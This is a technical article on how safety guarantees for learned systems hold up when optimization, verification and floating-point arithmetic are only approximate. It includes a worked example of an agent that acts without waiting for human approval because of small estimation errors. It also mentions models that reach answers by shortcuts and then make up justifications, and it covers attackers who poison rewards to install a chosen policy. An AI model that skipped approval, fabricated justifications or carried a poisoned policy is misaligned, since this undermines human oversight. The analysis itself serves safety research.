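# Safety guarantees for learned systems when optimization is only approximate

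## What does a safety guarantee for a learned system assume to be exact?

A safety guarantee for a learned system is a theorem that the system stays safe as long as certain assumptions hold, or a checkable object that backs such a theorem. Engineers train a learned system by adjusting the numerical parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until it fits data or earns reward, instead of writing a rule for every case. Such systems steer vehicles, control robots and generate text. Researchers in control theory, formal verification and AI safety want guarantees about them because tests cover only the cases somebody tried. Many also use the word *certificate*, mostly for the checkable object.

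Many of the theorems assume exact computation of the best possible behaviour, the solution of an optimization problem, a probability, or the output of a network. Real machines compute all of these approximately. How much of a guarantee still holds depends on the form of the theorem and on how one measures the error.

### The form of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a guarantee as the product of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model. At its strongest, this evidence is a proof covering all inputs, though even a proof holds only relative to the world model. The evidence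 can also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation or, weaker still, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

One common form of safety theorem is that a system is safe if its policy maximizes a given objective. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it observes, and an objective is the number the policy is meant to maximize. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a theorem of this form for a one-round game in which an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself off. The objective is a weighted sum of five scores, with deference to the human weighted so heavily that the other four scores cannot outweigh it. Every optimal policy therefore waits. The theorem does not cover policies that score even slightly below the best, which Nayebi addresses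 with a separate result. Some theorems assume much more. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves safety for an agent that reasons from a universal Bayesian prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the environment. The paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

The other shape runs: if this inequality holds at every state, the system is safe. The standard example is the barrier function, which Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, set out as three conditions. With the sign chosen so that non-negative values mean safe, they require a function $h$ of the state such that

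- $h(x) \ge 0$ at every state where the system may start;
- $h(x) < 0$ at every unsafe state;
- $h(\text{next state}) \ge \lambda\, h(x)$ at every state that is not unsafe, for some fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The proof is by induction. The system starts with $h$ at zero or above, and the third condition keeps it there after each step. Since $h$ is negative in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. The constant $\lambda$ limits how fast $h$ can fall toward zero, so at $\lambda = 0.9$ it can shrink by at most 10% per step.

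This approach avoids examining whole trajectories, of which there are infinitely many, by checking a condition at each state. But the argument works only if the condition holds at every state the system can visit, with the true next state and the action the machine really takes. This requirement is unusually easy to see in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026), which builds the conditions into the loss, the number that training minimizes, so that a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. A loss of 0.0001 is excellent by ordinary training standards, but it doesn't prove that the certificate is valid.

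### How to measure an error

A margin is how far a safety condition is from failing, in the units in which one measures it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a simulated car on a race track, and for each state they take the smallest of several distances to a limit: metres to the edge of the track, and the slack left in the bounds on speed and turning rate. (This minimum mixes units, so a margin of 0.1 means little until one knows which limit is nearest.)

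A safety margin can compensate for error. In a second simulation, with a more realistic car, Wang and colleagues built a safety filter from a simplified model of the vehicle. The filter overrides a driving command that would endanger the car. At one setting, the filtered car finished 98% of 100 trials without a collision and passed 125.5 gates along the track on average. When the researchers shrank the region that the filter treated as safe by 0.05, in the units of the certificate, the safety rate rose to 100% and the average number of gates passed fell only to 124.9. However, 100 trials without a collision don't prove that the car is safe, since a car that crashed in 3% of trials would still complete 100 without a crash about one time in twenty.

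If an inequality must hold at every state, its margin should be compared with the worst-case error, which is the largest error over all the cases the theorem covers. Training reduces the average error over some distribution of data, and tests usually report that average, but a small average error does not imply a small worst-case error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization finds, since optimization moves away from those examples.

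Averages can also hide changes that cancel. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested the same probes, small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity, under different numerical settings. Two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the shift in overall accuracy suggested, because verdicts flipped in both directions about equally.

There are options between the two measures. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes the maximum error only over states that a run can occupy while a shield restricts the agent's actions, rather than over every conceivable state. Another option is a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues checked their learned certificates by simulating a million random starting states for two seconds each. The resulting bound allows up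 to 1% of the certified starting states to be unsafe, and there is a one in ten billion chance that the bound is wrong because of an unlucky sample. This may be enough for a simulated racing car, but it doesn't guarantee safety at every state.

Errors can also add up over time. Objectives for agents usually sum rewards over many steps, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so an error of 0.01 in every reward can become an error of 1 in the total. Choosing actions by an approximate total can magnify the error further. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. Suppose an agent's estimate of its future discounted reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, and the agent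 always takes the action that looks best by that estimate. It then falls short of the best policy by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $198\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is pessimistic but finite, and it shows why the size of an error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the problem can magnify it. Numerical analysts call the largest such magnification factor a condition number.

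### Where the error comes from

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a name to the belief that training yields a model which really does optimize its objective: the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They argue that it practically never holds, and they split the shortfall into parts that are standard in statistical learning theory. Write $L(f)$ for the loss of a model $f$ on the situations it will meet in use, where lower is better. Let $f^*$ be the best of all possible functions, $f_{\text{class}}$ the best one that the chosen kind of network can represent, $f_{\text{data}}$ the one in that class that best fits the training data, and $\hat f$ the model that training actually returned. Then

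$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f) - L(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{data}}) - L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

Approximation error comes from a limited model class, estimation error from finite data, and optimization error from stopping the search before it reaches the best fit. For example, if the losses are 0.02 for $f^*$, 0.05 for $f_{\text{class}}$, 0.09 for $f_{\text{data}}$ and 0.10 for $\hat f$, then the loss of $\hat f$ is 0.08 higher than that of $f^*$, with 0.03 from approximation, 0.04 from estimation and 0.01 from optimization.

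The optimization term can be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can be. They are right about approximation and estimation. But the model $f_{\text{data}}$ is only the best fit to the training data, and a search that stops early can return a model that performs better in use. If $\hat f$ had a loss of 0.07 in the example, the optimization term would be $-0.02$. Engineers stop training early on purpose for this reason. This barely affects the main conclusion, because the assumption would hold only if the terms cancelled exactly, but it does mean that longer training need not bring a system closer to what a theorem assumes.

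Three further sources of error lie outside this sum. One is that the objective may be wrong. Maier and colleagues treat the difference between the function developers wrote down and what they wanted as a separate gap, which even a perfect optimizer would not close. Learning the objective from human feedback does not close it either, because the learned objective has its own approximation, estimation and optimization errors.

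The world model may be wrong too. Lv and colleagues consider a case where a new obstacle appears after a controller with a valid barrier function is deployed. The proof is still correct, but only for a world without the obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a proof covering $n$ steps supports a probability of safety of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the bound falls to 37% over a thousand steps.

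Rounding comes last, when the machine runs the trained network. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers changes the result slightly, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the machine handles together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a language model on the same question. Both runs used a common 16-bit precision, and the model always picked the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

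### An agent that should wait

A guarantee proved for an exact maximizer can fail when an agent's value estimates are slightly wrong. In a small example, an agent can either wait for approval or act at once. Under its true objective, waiting is worth 1.0 and acting is worth 0.9, so an exact maximizer waits, and the theorem "every optimal policy waits" is correct. But if the agent's estimate for waiting is 0.06 too low and its estimate for acting is 0.06 too high, it compares 0.94 with 0.96 and acts without waiting for approval.

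Both estimates are within 7% of the truth, but their errors are in opposite directions. Together they can reverse the order of two options whose values differ by less than 0.12, and here the difference is only 0.1. In general, if each value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the order of two options is guaranteed to be preserved only when their values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. Here the agent is sure to wait as long as the worst-case error stays below 0.05. If the values are discounted sums with $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady error of 0.0006 in each step's reward is enough to produce the 0.06 error.

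Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) derive the same factor of two for language models in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. Rounding cannot change which token scores highest if that token's lead is more than twice the largest change rounding makes to a score. They compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, and all 62 were among the 4.3% where the lead had been below 0.05. Even rare changes can affect later tokens, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In Khatri's experiments at a 16-bit precision, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs were producing different tokens in 25% of cases.

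The agent's mistake loses it 0.1 out of 1.0 by its true objective. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ can reduce a maximizer's value by at most $2\varepsilon$, here 0.12, so the loss is within the bound and the agent is still 90% as good as the best one. A theorem about achieved value would still hold with a modest correction, but the theorem about waiting is false of this agent, because it acted without approval. An agent can be close to optimal in value without being close to optimal in behaviour, and safety theorems are often about behaviour.

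Error can affect a guarantee in three ways. It can weaken the guarantee gradually. In Nayebi's version for approximate agents, the bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error and shrinks as the designer widens the margins. It can also void the guarantee suddenly, as when the error in the waiting example passes 0.05, or when a new obstacle makes one of the barrier conditions false and the theorem no longer applies. Or it can have no effect, because somebody checks the result. A neural network trained to be a barrier function may fail to be one, so *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) develops a method for verifying the finished network. If the verifier confirms the conditions at every state, it doesn't matter how roughly the training solved its optimization problem.

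## What do backward error and condition numbers say about a guarantee?

*Forward error* is the distance between a computed answer and the true one. *Backward error* is the smallest change to the problem that makes the computed answer exactly right. If we approximate the square root of 2 as 1.4, the forward error is about 0.014, or 1% of the true value. Because 1.4 is exactly the square root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04, or 2% of the original number.

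James Wilkinson developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, first for the zeros of polynomials and then, with more success, for linear algebra. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, gives the usual argument for it, which is that nobody can expect a better answer if the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty already in the data. If the 2 in the example came from a measurement that could be off by 5%, 1.4 is as good an answer as 1.41421.

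Suppose a safety guarantee covers the exact answer to the stated problem and to every problem within some distance of it. A computed answer whose backward error is below that distance is the exact answer to one of those problems, so the guarantee covers it too, however large its forward error.

The *condition number*, the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a small change in its data, connects the two kinds of error. For small errors, as Cucker (2014), in *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff*, explains, the rule is

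$$\text{forward error} \lesssim \text{condition number} \times \text{backward error}$$

with all errors relative to the size of the quantity. The condition number of the square root is ½, and half of 2% is indeed 1%.

An algorithm is *backward stable* if its backward error is small for every input, where "small" means a modest multiple of the error from rounding a single number (about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ in the common 64-bit format). A backward stable algorithm can still give an inaccurate answer when the problem's condition number is large, because the condition number doesn't depend on the algorithm. Some algorithms that are not backward stable still have forward errors as small as those of a backward stable algorithm. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) gives Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving linear equations, as an example.

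### Two nearly identical equations

Consider the system

$$x + y = 2, \qquad x + 1.0001\,y = 2.0001.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $0.0001\,y = 0.0001$, so the solution is $(1, 1)$. If the last number changes from 2.0001 to 2, the subtraction leaves $0.0001\,y = 0$, and the solution moves to $(2, 0)$. A change of 0.005% in one number has changed both unknowns by 100%, a magnification of about 20,000. Moving the two right-hand numbers in opposite directions has a larger effect. With 2.0001 in the first equation and 2 in the second, the solution is $(3.0001, -1)$, and the magnification is about 40,000. This is the largest magnification possible, so the condition number is about 40,000.

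Suppose a solver returns $(2, 0)$ for the original system, whose true solution is $(1, 1)$. Substituting the answer back doesn't require knowing the true solution, and gives left sides of 2 and 2 instead of 2 and 2.0001. The equations are nearly satisfied, but the answer has a relative error of 100%. Whether this matters for safety depends on the safety condition. If the condition is $x + y \le 2.1$, both the computed and true solutions satisfy it. If it is $x \le 1.5$, the computed solution causes a false alarm. The reverse case is dangerous. If the second right-hand side is 2 instead of 2.0001, the true solution is $(2, 0)$, and a solver that returns $(1, 1)$ has an equally small backward error. The system would then be judged safe even though the true $x$ violates the condition.

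*Principles of backward error analysis* shows that each factor of ten in the condition number removes one digit of accuracy, so a condition number of 40,000 removes between four and five digits. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen digits, so eleven remain accurate. A 16-bit format that carries three digits would have no accurate digits left.

The system is so sensitive because its two left sides are nearly the same. If the coefficient 1.0001 were 1, they would be identical, and there would be either no solution or infinitely many. Mathematicians call the matrix of coefficients *singular* in that case. The Condition Number Theorem, which Cucker reviews, makes the connection exact:

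$$\kappa(A) = \frac{\|A\|}{d(A, \Sigma)}$$

Here $\kappa(A)$ is the condition number of the matrix $A$, $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and $d(A, \Sigma)$ is the distance from $A$ to the nearest singular matrix. In the example, $\|A\|$ is about 2 and the distance is about 0.00005, since shifting each of the four coefficients by about 0.000025 in the right direction makes $A$ singular. The ratio of $\|A\|$ to the distance is again 40,000.

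*Condition number and matrices* (2017) gives the main step for half of the proof. If a matrix $E$ is singular, then $Ev = 0$ for some non-zero vector $v$. So $v = A^{-1}(A - E)v$, which is possible only if $\|A^{-1}\| \cdot \|A - E\|$ is at least 1. Therefore no singular matrix is closer to $A$ than $1/\|A^{-1}\|$. The other half of the proof is to find a singular matrix at exactly that distance.

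### The distance to a different verdict

The ordinary condition number is useless for yes-or-no problems such as safety verdicts. As Cucker points out, it is zero wherever a small enough change does not affect the verdict, and infinite on the boundary between yes and no. Jim Renegar championed using the theorem above as the definition instead, which makes the condition number the inverse of the distance to the boundary, up to a scaling factor. If a car passes an obstacle with 50 centimetres to spare, no error below 50 centimetres in the computed gap can change the verdict. With 1 centimetre to spare, the condition number is fifty times as large, and the gap must be computed fifty times as accurately.

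The same definition works for a choice between two options. If one option leads by $m$, errors below $m/2$ in each value cannot change the choice, so the nearest objective with a tie is at a distance of $m/2$. For the agent that should wait for approval, this distance is 0.05 and the condition number is 20. At an exact tie the distance is zero, so no error is tolerable.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this for agents that make a sequence of decisions. A small change in the rewards changes the value of each action by at most a fixed multiple of that change, but it can abruptly change the set of best actions if several are tied. Xu argues that ties are common when developers train language models to reason, because many chains of reasoning end in the same correct answer and a reward based only on the answer scores them equally. Developers can add a small penalty for length to tip the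 choice toward shorter reasoning, but noise in the reward also tips it, in a direction they did not choose. Xu uses the theory to explain several reported failures, such as models that find an answer by a shortcut and then make up a justification. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems are about exactly optimal policies, and trained models do not have exactly optimal policies.

Entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, can remove the jump. Xu proves that the best policy then varies continuously with the rewards. But that policy chooses randomly between waiting and acting, so there is no longer a theorem that every optimal policy waits. With a bonus of strength 0.05, the best policy for the waiting agent's true values waits with a probability of 88%. With the mistaken estimates of 0.94 for waiting and 0.96 for acting, it waits with a probability of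 40%.

Verification software has to cope with near-ties as well. A verifier typically asks whether some run of a system reaches an unsafe state, which it writes as a formula over the real numbers. Once such formulas contain the sine function, no algorithm can decide all of them exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore ask for less. Their procedures return one of two answers:

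- no unsafe run exists, up to the chosen number of steps;
- an unsafe run exists once the numerical terms in the formula may change by up to $\delta$.

The first answer is exactly true, and the second is exactly true of a nearby problem, so it has a backward error of at most $\delta$. This suits safety, because numerical error can never produce a false "safe", and it produces false alarms only for systems within $\delta$ of being unsafe. Gao and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists by laying a grid over the possible values and evaluating every function in the formula at every grid point to within $\delta/8$. The grid is fine enough that no function changes by more than $\delta/4$ between a point and its nearest grid point. If the formula has an exact solution, the values computed at the nearest grid point must be close to zero, and a threshold of $\delta/2$ separates the two answers.

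They add that a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny change would make it unsafe. That is fair if $\delta$ is small in physical terms, but the physical deviation that $\delta$ allows depends on how the formula is written. For example, the condition $x = 0$ weakens to $|x| \le \delta$, while the equivalent condition $1000x = 0$ weakens to $|1000x| \le \delta$, which allows a deviation only a thousandth as large.

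Proofs by induction create a special difficulty here because they must cover every state in the safe set, including those on its edge, where the margin is zero. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, illustrate this with a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. The controller picks a new velocity at least every half second and steers back toward the centre whenever the cart is 1 or more away from it. The inductive step must cover a cart at exactly 2 that is about to move inward. This cart is safe, but a method that requires room between the starting states and the unsafe ones cannot prove it. Platzer and Qian require room only after the start. For systems that follow polynomial differential equations over a limited time, they give an algorithm that either proves safety or correctly reports that safety fails under a perturbation of size $\delta$.

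The distance to a different verdict also depends on which perturbations one counts. In another of their examples, an object starts at rest on the edge of the safe region and accelerates inward. Any constant velocity error toward the unsafe side, however small, immediately carries it over the edge. An error that starts at zero and grows as $t/4$ never does. The system's margin is therefore zero when measured against constant errors and positive when measured against errors of the second kind, so an engineer has to know which kind the real machine makes.

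### An almost optimal choice is exactly optimal for something else

Backward error also applies to suboptimal choices. If an agent makes a single choice and picks an option worth $\varepsilon$ less than the best one, that choice is exactly optimal for an objective that differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon/2$. We can construct this objective by raising the value of the chosen option by $\varepsilon/2$ and lowering every option that is still worth more to the same level. No value changes by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and the chosen option is now tied for best. A smaller change would not be enough, because the changes to the chosen option and the best one must together close a gap of $\varepsilon$.

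The agent that acted without approval took an option worth 0.9 over one worth 1.0. That choice is exactly optimal for an objective on which both options are worth 0.95, so "every optimal policy waits" is false for that objective. But the theorem holds for every objective less than 0.05 away from the original, so it covers any agent whose choice is less than 0.1 below the best. A theorem about exact optimizers can therefore extend to approximate ones if someone proves it for a neighbourhood of objectives.

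With a sequence of decisions the construction takes more care. Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy, which picks one action in each state without any randomness, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total discounted reward it earns from state $s$. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much more the agent would earn by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Now lower the reward of each better action by its advantage:

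$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max\big(0,\; A^\pi(s,a)\big)$$

The policy never takes the actions whose rewards have changed, so $V^\pi$ stays the same in every state. A better action used to have value $V^\pi(s) + A^\pi(s,a)$, and it now has value $V^\pi(s)$. No single deviation from the policy now increases the expected return. By a standard result in dynamic programming, no combination of deviations does either, so the policy is exactly optimal for $R'$.

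This works for any deterministic policy, including a disastrous one. To learn that a policy is optimal for some objective is therefore to learn nothing, and what matters is how far that objective is from the stated one. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, came to the same question from computer security. They consider an attacker who alters the rewards in a training set so that the learner adopts a policy of the attacker's choice, and they prove that this is always possible. They also bound the cost. For each state, take the value of the best action and subtract the value of the action that the target policy picks, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. Let $\Delta$ be the largest such shortfall in any state. If the attacker wants to keep the largest change to any reward as small as possible, that change lies between

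$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta.$$

Ma and colleagues also want the target policy to be best by a small margin, which they add to $\Delta$. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and both ends of the range equal $\Delta/2$, as in the single choice. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the range runs from $0.005\Delta$ to $0.995\Delta$. The low end is possible when small changes to many later rewards can add up to close the gap.

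### A small loss can come with a large backward error

The quantity $\Delta$ is a maximum over all states, however rarely the policy visits them. Suppose that one run in a million reaches an emergency, where the agent can stop, for a reward of 1, or carry on, for a reward of 0, and either choice ends the run. A policy that carries on in an emergency but is optimal everywhere else loses one millionth in expected return. To make this policy optimal, each of the two rewards in the emergency must change by ½, so that stopping and carrying on become equally good. That change is 500,000 times the loss. Applying the rule for a single choice to the expected return would underestimate it as half a millionth.

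In general, write $g(s)$ for the policy's shortfall in state $s$. Then

$$\text{expected loss} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g(s_t)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \max_s g(s),$$

where the expectation is over the states $s_t$ that the policy itself visits. A small expected loss therefore puts no useful limit on the change of objective that would explain the policy, and small suboptimality is not backward stability. The implication does hold in the other direction. If a policy is exactly optimal for rewards that differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, it loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on the original ones.

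This is a problem for safety because many of the theorems are about emergencies and requests to shut down, which are rare in most training data. A test of average return would need about a million runs to include the emergency in the example even once.

A more lenient measure than the maximum would weight a change to the rewards in each state by how often the policy gets there. This would make the backward error in the example tiny, but it would also make the theorem harder to prove, because the theorem would have to hold for every objective that is close by the same measure. These include objectives that reward the agent for carrying on in an emergency, and a safety theorem that held for all of them would be close to worthless.

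Backward error also depends on what is allowed to change. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* gives the example of $\cos(3x^2 + 2)$, where one has to decide whether the 3 and the 2 are constants or data. In a simpler case, a computer returns exactly 1 for $x + 1$ when $x$ is tiny but nonzero. If the 1 in the formula is a constant, only $x = 0$ gives that answer exactly, so the backward error is 100%. If the 1 is data, a tiny change to it accounts for the result. For an agent, a designer might fix the objective as a weighted sum of several scores and let only the weights vary, as long as they stay positive. An option that is worse than another on every score is then not optimal for any choice of weights, so it has no finite backward error.

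### Deriving backward error bounds automatically

Numerical analysts have mostly worked out backward error bounds by hand. *BEAN* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) presents the first tool that derives guaranteed bounds from the text of a program. The tool is a small programming language called Bean. Types in ordinary languages prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a word. Bean's types also bound how much each input might have to change to make the computed result exact.

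Bean builds a program's error bounds from bounds for single operations. A computer's sum of $a$ and $b$ equals $(a + b)e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, roughly the error of rounding one number. This equals $ae^{\delta} + be^{\delta}$, the exact sum of two slightly different inputs. For a product, one can split the error equally between the factors or put it all on one. In the dot product $x_0y_0 + x_1y_1$, each multiplication puts $\varepsilon/2$ on each of its factors and the addition puts a further $\varepsilon$ on each, so Bean's bound is $3\varepsilon/2$ for every input. This bound is correct but not the tightest possible, because splitting the addition's error between the factors as well would reduce it to $\varepsilon$.

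Backward analysis is useful for dot products. When two vectors are perpendicular, their dot product is zero, so any error is infinitely large relative to it. A bound on the relative forward error is then useless, but the backward error bound remains small.

Kellison and colleagues compared Bean's results with textbook worst-case bounds on five standard routines, putting all the error on one input, and the two agreed in every case. For the dot product of two vectors of length 500, the bound is $5.55 \times 10^{-14}$. Bean's measured running time grew much faster than the number of operations, although they describe it as linear. Bean needed 0.04 seconds for a dot product with 99 operations and 30 seconds for one with 999. Multiplying a 50 × 50 matrix by a vector took 1,000 seconds, and layers in modern neural networks are far larger.

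Bean's main restriction is that a program may not use an input twice if that input carries backward error, because each use may require a different change to it. If one part of a program is exact for $x = 1.001$ and another for $x = 0.999$, there may be no single $x$ for which both are exact. Bean can handle $ax^2 + bx$ because the programmer can assign all the error to $a$ and $b$ and leave $x$ unchanged. The type system is sound, meaning that every program it accepts satisfies its bound, but it also rejects some backward stable programs, such as $xy + y$.

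Zielinski and Hsu (2026), in *Synthesizing Backward Error Bounds, Backward*, recover many of these with a tool called eggshel, which can handle an input that is used more than once if every use needs the same change. In $x + xy$, for example, it assigns the multiplication's error to $y$. The addition's error then multiplies both terms by the same factor $e^{\delta}$, and changing $x$ alone accounts for this because $x$ occurs once in each term. The tool can also prove that the usual program for the length of a two-dimensional vector, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, is backward stable.

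Zielinski and Hsu also explain why one cannot simply chain backward stable programs. Suppose program $g$ takes the output of program $f$ as its input. Because $g$ is stable, the final result is exact for a slightly different intermediate value. But the stability of $f$ only guarantees that the value it actually computed is exact for some nearby input, and there may be no such input for the slightly different value. They propose a stronger definition that requires a nearby input for every value close to the computed output, which makes it safe to chain programs that meet it.

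Some programs have no backward error bound under any definition of this kind. The standard example is the outer product, which takes two lists of numbers and returns a table of all their products. With the lists (1.1, 1.3) and (1.2, 1.7), the exact table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.32 & 1.87 \\ 1.56 & 2.21 \end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{which rounds to two digits as}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.3 & 1.9 \\ 1.6 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

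In every exact table of this kind, the two diagonal products are equal, and here $1.32 \times 2.21 = 1.87 \times 1.56$. In the rounded table they are 2.86 and 3.04, so it is not the outer product of any pair of lists. Matrix multiplication has a related problem. Each column of the rounded result is exact for a slightly different first matrix, but usually no single first matrix produces all the columns. A neural network multiplies matrices this way in every layer when it processes a batch of inputs, so there may be no single set of nearby weights that produces the computed outputs for the whole batch.

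Kellison (2025) observes in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* that most programs have some bound on their forward error, even if it is uselessly large, but many have no bound on their backward error. For those, numerical analysts often settle for mixed stability, where the computed answer is close to the exact answer to a nearby problem. To guarantee the safety of such a program, the theorem has to hold for nearby problems, and the exact answers to those problems have to satisfy the safety condition with enough margin to absorb the remaining error.

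## Can a network that was proved safe misbehave on a real computer?

Yes, because most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on the real numbers, but no computer evaluates that function exactly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers usually convert a trained network to a file in a standard format called ONNX, which the verifier then analyses. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. The file lists the weights and the operations, but it doesn't fix the order in which a machine must add the numbers.

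The *ideal network* is the function computed with exact real numbers. The *deployed network* is the function a particular machine computes, with that machine's precision and order of operations. A safety proof for the ideal network also holds for the deployed one if their outputs always differ by less than the safety margin.

Robustness is a common property to prove. An image classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same label to every nearby image, where "nearby" might mean that no pixel differs by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an image $x$, let $f(x)$ be the score of that label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is robust if $f(x)$ is positive for every nearby image $x$, and the margin is the smallest value of $f$ on those images.

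### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually represent real numbers in *floating point*, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that says where the point goes. Single precision, which takes up 32 bits, has 24 significant digits. That is enough for every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. If a machine adds 1 to $2^{24}$, the result lies exactly halfway between the two, and the standard rule rounds it back down to $2^{24}$. Working from left to right in single precision, the machine therefore gets

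$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 0.$$

In double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits, the same sum gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the machine subtracts before adding the 1. The order of additions can change a floating-point result, even though it doesn't affect the sum of real numbers.

Large networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many small processing units and then combine the partial sums. The order of the additions can therefore vary with the hardware and the batch size, and on some machines it changes from one run to the next.

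Rounding a single number changes it by a relative error of at most $u$, which depends on the format:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative rounding error $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64-bit) | 53 | $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Single precision (32-bit) | 24 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| TF32 | 11 | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 8 | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

When a machine adds $n$ numbers, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most about

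$$(n-1)\,u\,\big(|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|\big).$$

The bound depends on the sum of the terms' absolute values, so it can be far larger than the sum itself. In the example, the absolute values add up to about $2^{25}$, which gives a bound of 4, while the exact sum and the actual error are both 1. The condition number of the addition is the sum of the absolute values divided by the absolute value of the sum, here about 34 million. If all the terms have the same sign, this ratio is 1 and the relative error stays below about $(n-1)u$.

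### How rounding errors grow from layer to layer

Each layer of a network receives a slightly wrong input from the layer before it, may magnify the error, and adds new rounding errors of its own. Suppose that no layer magnifies an error by more than a factor $\Lambda$ and that none adds more than $\psi$. Then the error $e_m$ after layer $m$ satisfies

$$e_m \le \Lambda\, e_{m-1} + \psi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_L \le \psi\,\frac{\Lambda^L - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

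after $L$ layers. With $\Lambda = 2$, the bound is 1,023 times $\psi$ after ten layers and $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ times $\psi$ after 48. If $\psi$ is about the rounding error of single precision, the second bound is roughly 17 million, which is useless for outputs of ordinary size. With $\Lambda = 1.05$, the factor after 48 layers is only 188.

Worst-case bounds on rounding error tend to grow exponentially with depth because they assume that every layer magnifies the error as much as it can and that every new error pushes in the most damaging direction. Actual rounding errors have mixed signs and partly cancel.

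Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, carry out this analysis for the transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and each block of the network adds its output to the list. Before a block uses the list, it normalizes it, which means that it rescales the numbers to a standard overall size. If the numbers in the list have become large, normalization shrinks the errors in them too. The bound therefore depends on how the list grows:

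- if its size stays constant, the bound grows exponentially with depth;
- if its size grows like the square root of the depth, the exponent also grows only like the square root;
- if its size grows in proportion to depth, the bound grows like a power of the depth.

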